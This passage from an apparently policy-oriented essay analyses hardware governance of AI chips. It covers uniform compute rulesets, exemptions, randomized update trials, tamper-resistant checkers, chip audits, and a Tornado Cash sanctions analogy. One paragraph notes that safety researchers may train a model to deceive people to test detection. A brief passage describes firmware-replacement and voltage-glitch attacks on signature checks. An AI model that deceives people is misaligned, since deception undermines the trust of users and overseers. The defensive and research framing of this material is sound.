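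On an AI chip, a uniform rule could contain the second kind but not the first. The permanent firmware would check the program and model against a public list and tell the ruleset only "approved" or "unapproved". The rule might then be:

`block if total_operations > 10^25 and workload_unapproved`

Any owner could use the exemption by running the approved workload if the approved programs and models were available to everyone. Broad categories, such as recommender systems, are harder to check than exact programs because developers could disguise other work as belonging to the category.

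**Hospitals** would usually need no special treatment. Most run finished models, and a cluster of a few hundred chips would fit within a generous guaranteed minimum. For larger systems, an authority could permanently approve a medical model. An exemption for hospitals by name would often miss the chips they use, because many hospitals rent computing power from cloud companies. Hospitals would lose flexibility, because retraining an approved model on their own patients' data would change the model's fingerprint and require a new approval.

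**Safety researchers** are a harder case because their work can look like the misuse they want to prevent. For example, they may train a model to deceive people to find out whether a test can detect it. Petrie and colleagues suggest a rule that prevents chips from ever sending a model to hardware outside the flexHEG system if its training run was above a certain size. A similar rule could let any owner do risky training, but only if the model stayed encrypted on the cluster where it was made. C could then do the same experiments as a university, but neither could release the model. Researchers could not share it with colleagues elsewhere, and an owner with bad intentions could still learn from the results.

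**Armed forces** may refuse to run any rules that foreign governments can update. A state could give them a separate fleet of chips whose keys only the state holds, or chips without guarantee processors. Either choice avoids writing a military exemption into everyone else's rules. But governments that keep unrestricted chips for themselves have less reason to make the rules mild, and they could quietly use military chips for commercial training. Aarne and Petrie would require a registry and some oversight of AI chips without guarantee processors, but they admit that nobody could conclusively prove that no secret government data centres exist.

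### Trying an update on 1% of the chips

Installing the same update on every chip at the same time creates its own risk, because one mistake can disable them all.

A similar failure happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that used its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers kept crashing whenever they started, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

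According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the file made the software check a 21st input when the software supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike released new versions of the software itself in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind. But it sent files like this one to everyone at once, because they contained data for the program to interpret rather than new program code. The company later began releasing these files in stages too.

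A ruleset is also data that a permanent program interprets, so the lesson applies to AI chips. The firmware's language check would reject a rule that refers to a missing entry. Some errors would still get through, but a trial on a small part of the fleet would catch many of them.

If the key holders choose which chips go first, they can send C a damaging update and call it a trial. Volunteers would avoid that problem, but they might not use the same hardware as everybody else. A public random draw avoids both. First, the key holders publish the update in the transparency log. Then several independent organisations reveal random numbers that they had committed to in advance, and anyone can combine them into a single number r. Let u be the update's fingerprint, i a chip's identity number and H a hash function that gives a 256-bit number. The chip's permanent firmware installs the update early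 if

H(r, u, i) < 2^256 / 100.

The function spreads its results evenly, so every chip has a 1% chance of joining the trial. In the invented fleet, about 10,000 of the million chips would join. C would have about 1,500 of them, or between roughly 1,420 and 1,580 in 95% of draws, and J would have about 200. Nobody can steer the trial towards C, because the update is public before anyone knows r.

A trial of this size would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one chip in 1,000, since about ten of its chips would have the fault. The trial would have only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects one in 100,000.

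Drawing individual chips would disrupt more work than necessary. With eight chips in each server, a 1% draw would affect nearly 8% of the servers, and a failed chip could interrupt a job running on thousands of others. It would be better to draw whole servers, using a single number that the manufacturer gives to all the chips in a server. The trial would then affect 1,250 servers instead of about 9,700.

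Chips in the trial can run version 9 alongside version 8 and record where the two disagree, while still obeying version 8 until version 9 takes effect for everyone. The rules then stay the same for all owners during the trial, and owners whose chips are drawn for it are no worse off unless the update crashes. If it crashes, the firmware goes back to version 8. This option ends when version 9 takes effect for everyone, because owners could otherwise cause crashes on purpose to escape a stricter rule.

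The firmware also has to end the trial after a fixed time, perhaps a week, after which the update goes to every chip or to none. The trial delays urgent security repairs, so the designer might allow a one-day trial for those. A shorter trial would be more likely to miss a fault that takes several days to appear.

### A narrow exception for individual chips

A designer who finds the remaining losses too large could allow a few exceptions. The permanent firmware would accept a list of chips that must drop to their guaranteed minimum, subject to strict conditions. For the invented fleet, they might be:

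- The list holds at most 1,000 chips at any time.
- No chip stays on it for more than 30 days in a year.
- A court signs the list as well as the key holders.
- The list and the court's order appear in the transparency log before they take effect.

Every chip would read the whole list and ignore it if it had more than 1,000 entries. The log's witnesses would make sure that there was only one list. A limit on each order instead of the whole list would be useless, because 150 orders could cover all of C's chips.

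C could lose at most 0.7% of its chips directly. The key holder might disrupt more by naming one chip in each of 1,000 servers, which could interrupt work on 8,000 chips, about 5% of C's total, until C rearranged its cluster. An owner with only 1,000 chips could lose all of them. The firmware could not set a limit for each owner because it has no information about who owns which chips.

A list this short would do little about smuggling, which is the main problem. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up 3% of the world's computing power, and 3% of the invented fleet is 30,000 chips. Even the largest single case that Epoch AI lists would need about 6,000 places at the same scale. But a list of 30,000 would let a captured key holder stop every chip belonging to a small owner such as I or J.

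There would also be pressure to extend an exception list, since every smuggling case that exceeded 1,000 chips would be an argument for a longer one. American export controls show how a targeted power can grow without anyone acting in bad faith. Epoch AI traces them from restrictions on chipmaking equipment and on particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019, to a ban on whole classes of advanced chips for China in October 2022. The government broadened the ban a year later and restricted another chip, the H20, in April 2025. The November 2026 rule added five countries through which smugglers might work, and lets the Secretary of Commerce add more. Many of these steps closed a gap left by earlier ones. The government has also relaxed some controls, including those on the H20 in July 2025, but it kept the power to bring them back.

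A court's signature would help only if the court was independent and heard the owner's side. The judge who ordered Apple to help the FBI did so before hearing from the company, although Apple could object afterwards. The fleet would also span several countries, and their governments would have to agree on a court. Requiring signatures from courts in two rival countries would make abuse much less likely, but it might also mean that no owner is ever listed.

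Police can usually handle a case involving a few hundred chips in a country that cooperates, and a list of 1,000 chips is too short to cover the large cases elsewhere. The exception therefore seems to offer too little to justify building a way to single out chips into every device.

### Cases, substitutes and remaining losses

| Case | Substitute for targeted power | What is still lost |
|---|---|---|
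| Smuggled chips | A location rule for every chip, and the ordinary training cap | Chips that stay in a permitted region, remote rentals and chips that someone has tampered with |
| Chips that a state reports missing | A count of anonymous licence requests | The count can reveal that someone is using the chips but can't stop them |
| Copied keys | Rejection of any key that has signed two conflicting statements | A thief who uses the key in only one place |
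| An offence that the chip can't see | Court orders, power and network cut-offs, and sanctions | Fast action, and any action where the local government protects the offender |
| Hospitals | The guaranteed minimum and approved medical models | Quick use of newly adapted models |
| Safety researchers | Permission for anyone to run contained experiments | Sharing the resulting models |
| Armed forces | A separate fleet or chips without guarantee processors | Equal restraint on the governments that sign the rules |
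| Faulty updates | A trial on a random 1% of chips | Up to a week's delay, and detection of rare faults |

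## Fixing the limit in hardware so that later updates cannot remove it

An update limit protects C only if the key holders can't remove it with another update. In the flexHEG design they could, because Petrie and Aarne let updates change the approval logic. A uniformity check or a ratchet in ordinary firmware is part of that logic, so the key holders could sign an update that removes it.

### Removing the limit in two steps

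Suppose the chips check each new ruleset and reject any that lists identity numbers. A key holder who wants to throttle C first signs version 8, which keeps the rules of version 7 but removes the check. Version 8 lists no identity numbers, so every chip accepts it. The key holder then signs version 9, which lists C's 150,000 chips, and the chips accept it because the check is gone.

The check can't reliably prevent this by inspecting version 8. If an update can be any program, no general method can determine how it will treat later updates. Requiring version 8 to contain a copy of the check wouldn't help, because other code in version 8 could skip the copy.

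Some changes to the approval process are useful, although banning them all would be simpler. Dalrymple wants the approval rules to be updatable so that one government or a small group could start the system and later share control with others, without making new chips. Key holders also need a way to replace lost or stolen keys. The designer therefore has to decide which changes the key holders may make, and put the code that enforces this decision where no update can change it.

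### Where the check belongs in the approval procedure

Petrie and Aarne's procedure ends as soon as it has counted the required number of valid signatures, k, so a content check placed after the count would never run on a properly signed update. The check therefore has to come first:

1. The chip rejects the file unless it is a ruleset in the restricted language or a change to one of a few permitted settings, such as the list of signers.
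2. It rejects the file if the contents break the limit.
3. It counts the signatures and rejects the file if there are fewer than k.
4. It writes the file to the memory reserved for rulesets and settings, and nowhere else.

Only the third step comes from Petrie and Aarne. The fourth step matters as much as the check, because an update that could overwrite other memory could erase the check.

Checking the contents before the signatures also lets outsiders test the limit. Anyone could write a ruleset that names an owner, load it without signatures and see whether the chip rejects it at the second step. If the chip checked signatures first, outsiders would need the key holders to sign forbidden updates.

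The chip must also confirm at start-up that the code for these steps is the original. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on such checks, in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it tests the signature. An owner might do this to escape the ruleset, but C has no reason to attack a limit that protects it. The key holder would need physical access to C's chips for this attack, and officials who had seized the chips would no longer need an update to stop C. A manufacturer that leaves the limit out is therefore a bigger threat.

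The manufacturer also signs firmware for other parts of the chip. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU, and some of them run a system controller with access to the entire GPU. Under government orders, Nvidia could sign controller firmware that slows every GPU on a list, without sending anything to the guarantee processor. The fixed check would have to cover this firmware too, which would be difficult if the guarantee processor were on a separate network card.

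### Four places to put the limit

**Read-only memory** is part of the chip's wiring, which the factory prints using patterns called masks. Petrie would store the public keys for checking licences this way, because someone could misconfigure keys written after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. A designer could put all the permanent firmware in read-only memory, including the code that counts operations. Even a signed update could not then change that firmware, but nobody could fix mistakes in it either.

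**One-time fuses** allow a few corrections. Antifuses, the suitable kind, start disconnected, and a high voltage connects them permanently. The factory could use them to store a fingerprint of the permanent firmware, and the chip would start only if its firmware matched. With space for three fingerprints, the key holders could replace faulty firmware twice. A captured key holder could also use either replacement to remove the limit.

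**A small fixed checker** would make only the four steps above permanent and leave the code that measures computations updatable. New measuring code could put the owner's identity into the record that the rules use. To prevent this, the checker could require a machine-checkable proof that the new code does not use identity. Key holders could then repair a faulty counter without being able to target C by name. A loosen-only limit would also need a counter that cannot be updated.

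**A higher signing threshold** would keep the limit correctable. In the invented fleet, a change to the limit could require all five governments instead of three. The threshold needs the same protection, because otherwise three governments could lower it to three and then remove the limit. Even this option needs some unchangeable code to recognise which updates affect the limit or the threshold.

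| Place | What key holders can still correct | If the limit contains an error | How outsiders can check the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only memory | Rulesets and permitted settings | It stays until new chips replace the old ones | Take apart a sample of chips and compare them with the design |
| One-time fuses | The permanent firmware, until the spaces run out | Key holders can repair it a few times | Sample the chips and read the fuses on each one |
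| Small fixed checker | Rulesets and, with a proof, measuring code | It stays, but there is less code to get wrong | Take apart a sample, with a much smaller circuit to compare |
| Higher signing threshold | Everything, if enough key holders agree | Key holders can repair it, but one of them can refuse | Compare firmware attestations with the public code, and sample the part that enforces the threshold |

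The small checker looks like the best choice for a limit that only keeps identity out of the rules. Engineers have a reasonable chance of proving a small program correct, and they could still repair most other faults.

Petrie and Aarne note that flaws in a permanent fallback can't be fixed without the users' cooperation. A designer could let users cooperate by putting a physical switch on the circuit board. The chip would accept a change to the checker only if all five governments signed it and somebody pressed the switch. C could then agree to a repair by pressing the switch, which no distant key holder could do for it. However, owners who benefited from a fault would leave it unrepaired, and a government could order companies in its own territory to press the switch.

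### Confirming that the chips match the design

A manufacturer could publish a good design and build a different one. Testing chips with forbidden updates would catch a missing check, but not a check that a secret code can turn off. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly selected chips. Petrie describes auditors taking chips apart and imaging the circuits, which destroys the chips.

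If the limit is missing from a fraction p of the chips, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of these is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

To have a 95% chance of finding a chip without the limit, auditors would need to test a random sample of about 300 chips if 1% lacked it, or about 3,000 if 0.1% did. A manufacturer might omit the limit only from C's chips, so C should also supply samples from its own deliveries. If none of C's chips had the limit, testing one of them would be enough to detect the omission.

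These figures depend on auditors recognising an altered circuit when they see one. Read-only memory makes this easier, because chips printed from the same masks should have the same contents. Leaving the limit out of only C's chips would require separate masks. Fuses give less assurance because the factory writes them on each chip individually.

Petrie and Aarne also consider field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Their regular structure might make physical tampering easier to spot, and auditors can inspect the published configuration. But an FPGA is poorly suited to a permanent limit unless something else prevents anyone from loading a new configuration.

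Even a chip that matches its design may be unsafe if the design has a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened the encryption standard Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend either that rival states design the components together and justify each choice, or that two blocs each supply a processor, with the device locking down if the processors' results differ.

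Locking down the chip when its two checkers disagree about an update would be dangerous, because either bloc could stop the chips by building in a disagreement. Keeping the current ruleset unless both checkers accept the new one would be safer. A single honest checker would then protect C, though a dishonest one could block every update. Three checkers with a two-thirds vote would tolerate one dishonest checker, whether it approved a forbidden update or rejected a good one.

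### Adding irreversible restrictions one at a time

Dalrymple's proposal avoids having to choose every permanent restriction before the first chip goes on sale. Key holders would start with broad powers and give some of them up later through updates that nobody could reverse. If S₁ is the set of updates that the chips accept at first and S₂ the set they accept after such a restriction, then

S₂ ⊆ S₁.

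Each restriction leaves the key holders with fewer options.

Dalrymple does not describe the circuits, but antifuses would suit the purpose. The designer could include code for several restrictions and give each one a fuse:

- No ruleset may use identity numbers.
- Every threshold must be one-sided.
- The number of signatures required may never fall.
- Updates may only loosen the rules.

The key holders could run the uniformity check for a year without enforcing it, see which updates it would have rejected, and correct its mistakes. A signed update would then set the fuse, after which the chip would enforce the check and reject any further change to the check's code.

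The restriction on signatures would suit a system that starts small. One government could start as the only signer, bring in four others and raise k to three, after which no later update could return control to one signer. Raising k to five would be risky, because losing a single key would end all updates, and chips whose rulesets expire would stop working.

A captured key holder could misuse the power to make restrictions permanent. If key holders could write their own restrictions, one of them might forbid every future ruleset that allowed C's kind of work, and honest successors could not undo it. Limiting key holders to a published list of restrictions prevents that, but they could still misuse the timing. For instance, they could raise the cap for friendly owners and then set the loosen-only fuse so that nobody could lower it again.

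Each fuse change also has to take effect on every chip. Petrie notes that antifuses need a high-voltage source, which someone may be able to disable. The chip should therefore read the fuse after setting it and accept no further updates until the change has worked. A chip that has been in storage can use the transparency log to find any fuse changes it missed.

Key holders might never give up power voluntarily, so the designer could make the permanent firmware set the fuses automatically two years after a chip's sale unless all five governments vote to delay. Buyers would then know what protection to expect, and any one government could prevent a delay by refusing to sign.

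### A token with a freeze function and a contract without one

Blockchains provide evidence of how governments treat changeable and permanent software. A blockchain is a public ledger kept by many independent computers. It can run programs called smart contracts, some of which are permanent, while others can be altered by their managers.

USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one US dollar. In June 2022, Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of its issuer, Circle, confirmed that USDC has a "blacklist" function for blocking addresses when the law requires it, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle ‘blacklists’ all Tornado Cash ETH addresses effectively freezing USDC*. This function is much like a chip ruleset that can name an owner.

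On 8 August the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The Treasury said the North Korean hacking group Lazarus had used it to launder more than $455 million. Circle announced that it and Centre, the consortium behind USDC, had blocked the sanctioned addresses. Blockchain data showed at least 75,000 USDC frozen, according to The Block's *Circle freezes USDC funds in Tornado Cash's US Treasury-sanctioned wallets*. Fortune (2022) found that Tether, another stablecoin issuer, had not blacklisted two sanctioned addresses holding about $296,000 of its tokens.

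Nobody could freeze Tornado Cash's own pools, the contracts that mix the deposits. Its developers could originally change them, but gave up that ability in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Holders of the project's voting tokens can't change the pools either. Judge Willett's opinion for a federal appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) explains that the pools kept running after the sanctions and that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

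The court ruled on 26 November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The law lets the Treasury block foreign "property", and the judges held that a contract is not property if nobody can control it or keep others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, according to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025) reports that the Treasury attributed the decision to a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" such sanctions raise.

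The case shows that a power to act against named targets can be used very quickly once a government demands it. Circle was obeying the law and the Treasury had a serious reason to act, so the case is not evidence of capture. It also shows a drawback of a permanent limit, since officials could not stop the pools from serving Lazarus.

The permanent contracts did not protect everything that depended on them. The frozen addresses included Tornado Cash's own USDC pool, where the code still worked but the tokens were subject to Circle's blacklist. Infura and Alchemy, two companies that connect applications to the blockchain, also blocked requests to Tornado Cash, according to ForkLog's *Circle freezes USDC on Tornado Cash addresses amid U.S. sanctions*. Similarly, a fixed checker on an AI chip would not help C much if a key holder could use the licence system or the GPU's other firmware against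 C.

Governments can also pressure people. Dutch authorities arrested one of Tornado Cash's developers, and American prosecutors charged two others. Engineers who build a limit that officials can't override might face similar pressure.

The ruling would not directly help a chip owner, because it rested on the meaning of "property", and an AI chip is clearly something a person can own and a government can seize. Willett also noted that Congress could update the law. Some legislation already requires certain organisations' smart contracts to "be capable of upgrade or amendment", according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, which warns that making these contracts changeable may expose them to sanctions again. A legislature could likewise ban AI chips whose limits nobody can remove.

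### How long the protection would last

A hardware limit applies only to chips that already contain it. A captured government that could not change C's chips could order manufacturers to leave the limit out of new ones. If the limit depended on fuses, the factory could stop setting them. Manufacturers would need new masks to remove a limit stored in read-only memory.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new generation of chips displaces the old one in frontier work in 2.7 to 3.9 years, or 3.7 to 7.9 years including the time needed to build a guarantee processor into all leading designs. Removing a limit would probably take less design work than adding a guarantee processor, so C's protected chips might be out of date in as little as 2.7 years, and probably in less than 7.9.

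The protection would lose much of its value before then. The table assumes that the world's AI computing power grows tenfold every two years, that all new chips lack the limit and that nobody retires an old chip. For simplicity, the invented fleet makes up all of the world's computing power at the start.

| Years after the unprotected chips go on sale | Share of computing power with the limit | C's share if it buys no new chips |
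|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15% |
| 1 | 32% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.15% |

C could run the same computations throughout, but after two years it would have a tenth of its original share. If it bought new chips to keep up, the key holder could throttle those. C might buy more of the older chips instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes research suggesting that developers who can't get the best chips have an incentive to use more of the weaker ones. Buying older chips would work only while protected ones were still for sale.

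The change of generation would also give the key holder a new way to target C. Once its friends had moved to new chips with separate keys, the key holder could let the old fleet's licence expire, leaving C with only its guaranteed minimum. Any other owners still using old chips would lose their licence too, but after three years those chips would provide only 3% of the world's computing power. In a loosen-only fleet, the designer could avoid this by not requiring licences, since missing an update would never let an owner escape a stricter rule.

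A guarantee processor on a replaceable network card might not last even that long, because a government could order C to install a card without the limit. The government would need C's cooperation or access to the building, so C would at least know about the order and could challenge it in court.

Aarne and Petrie want an international body to oversee chip production and confirm that new devices are built correctly. If new chips lacked the limit, its inspectors could report this before the first ones reached customers. The inspectors could not make a government restore the limit, but other governments could refuse to buy the chips, and owners would have time to stock up on protected ones. Even the shortest estimate, 2.7 years, is long enough to include a US congressional election.
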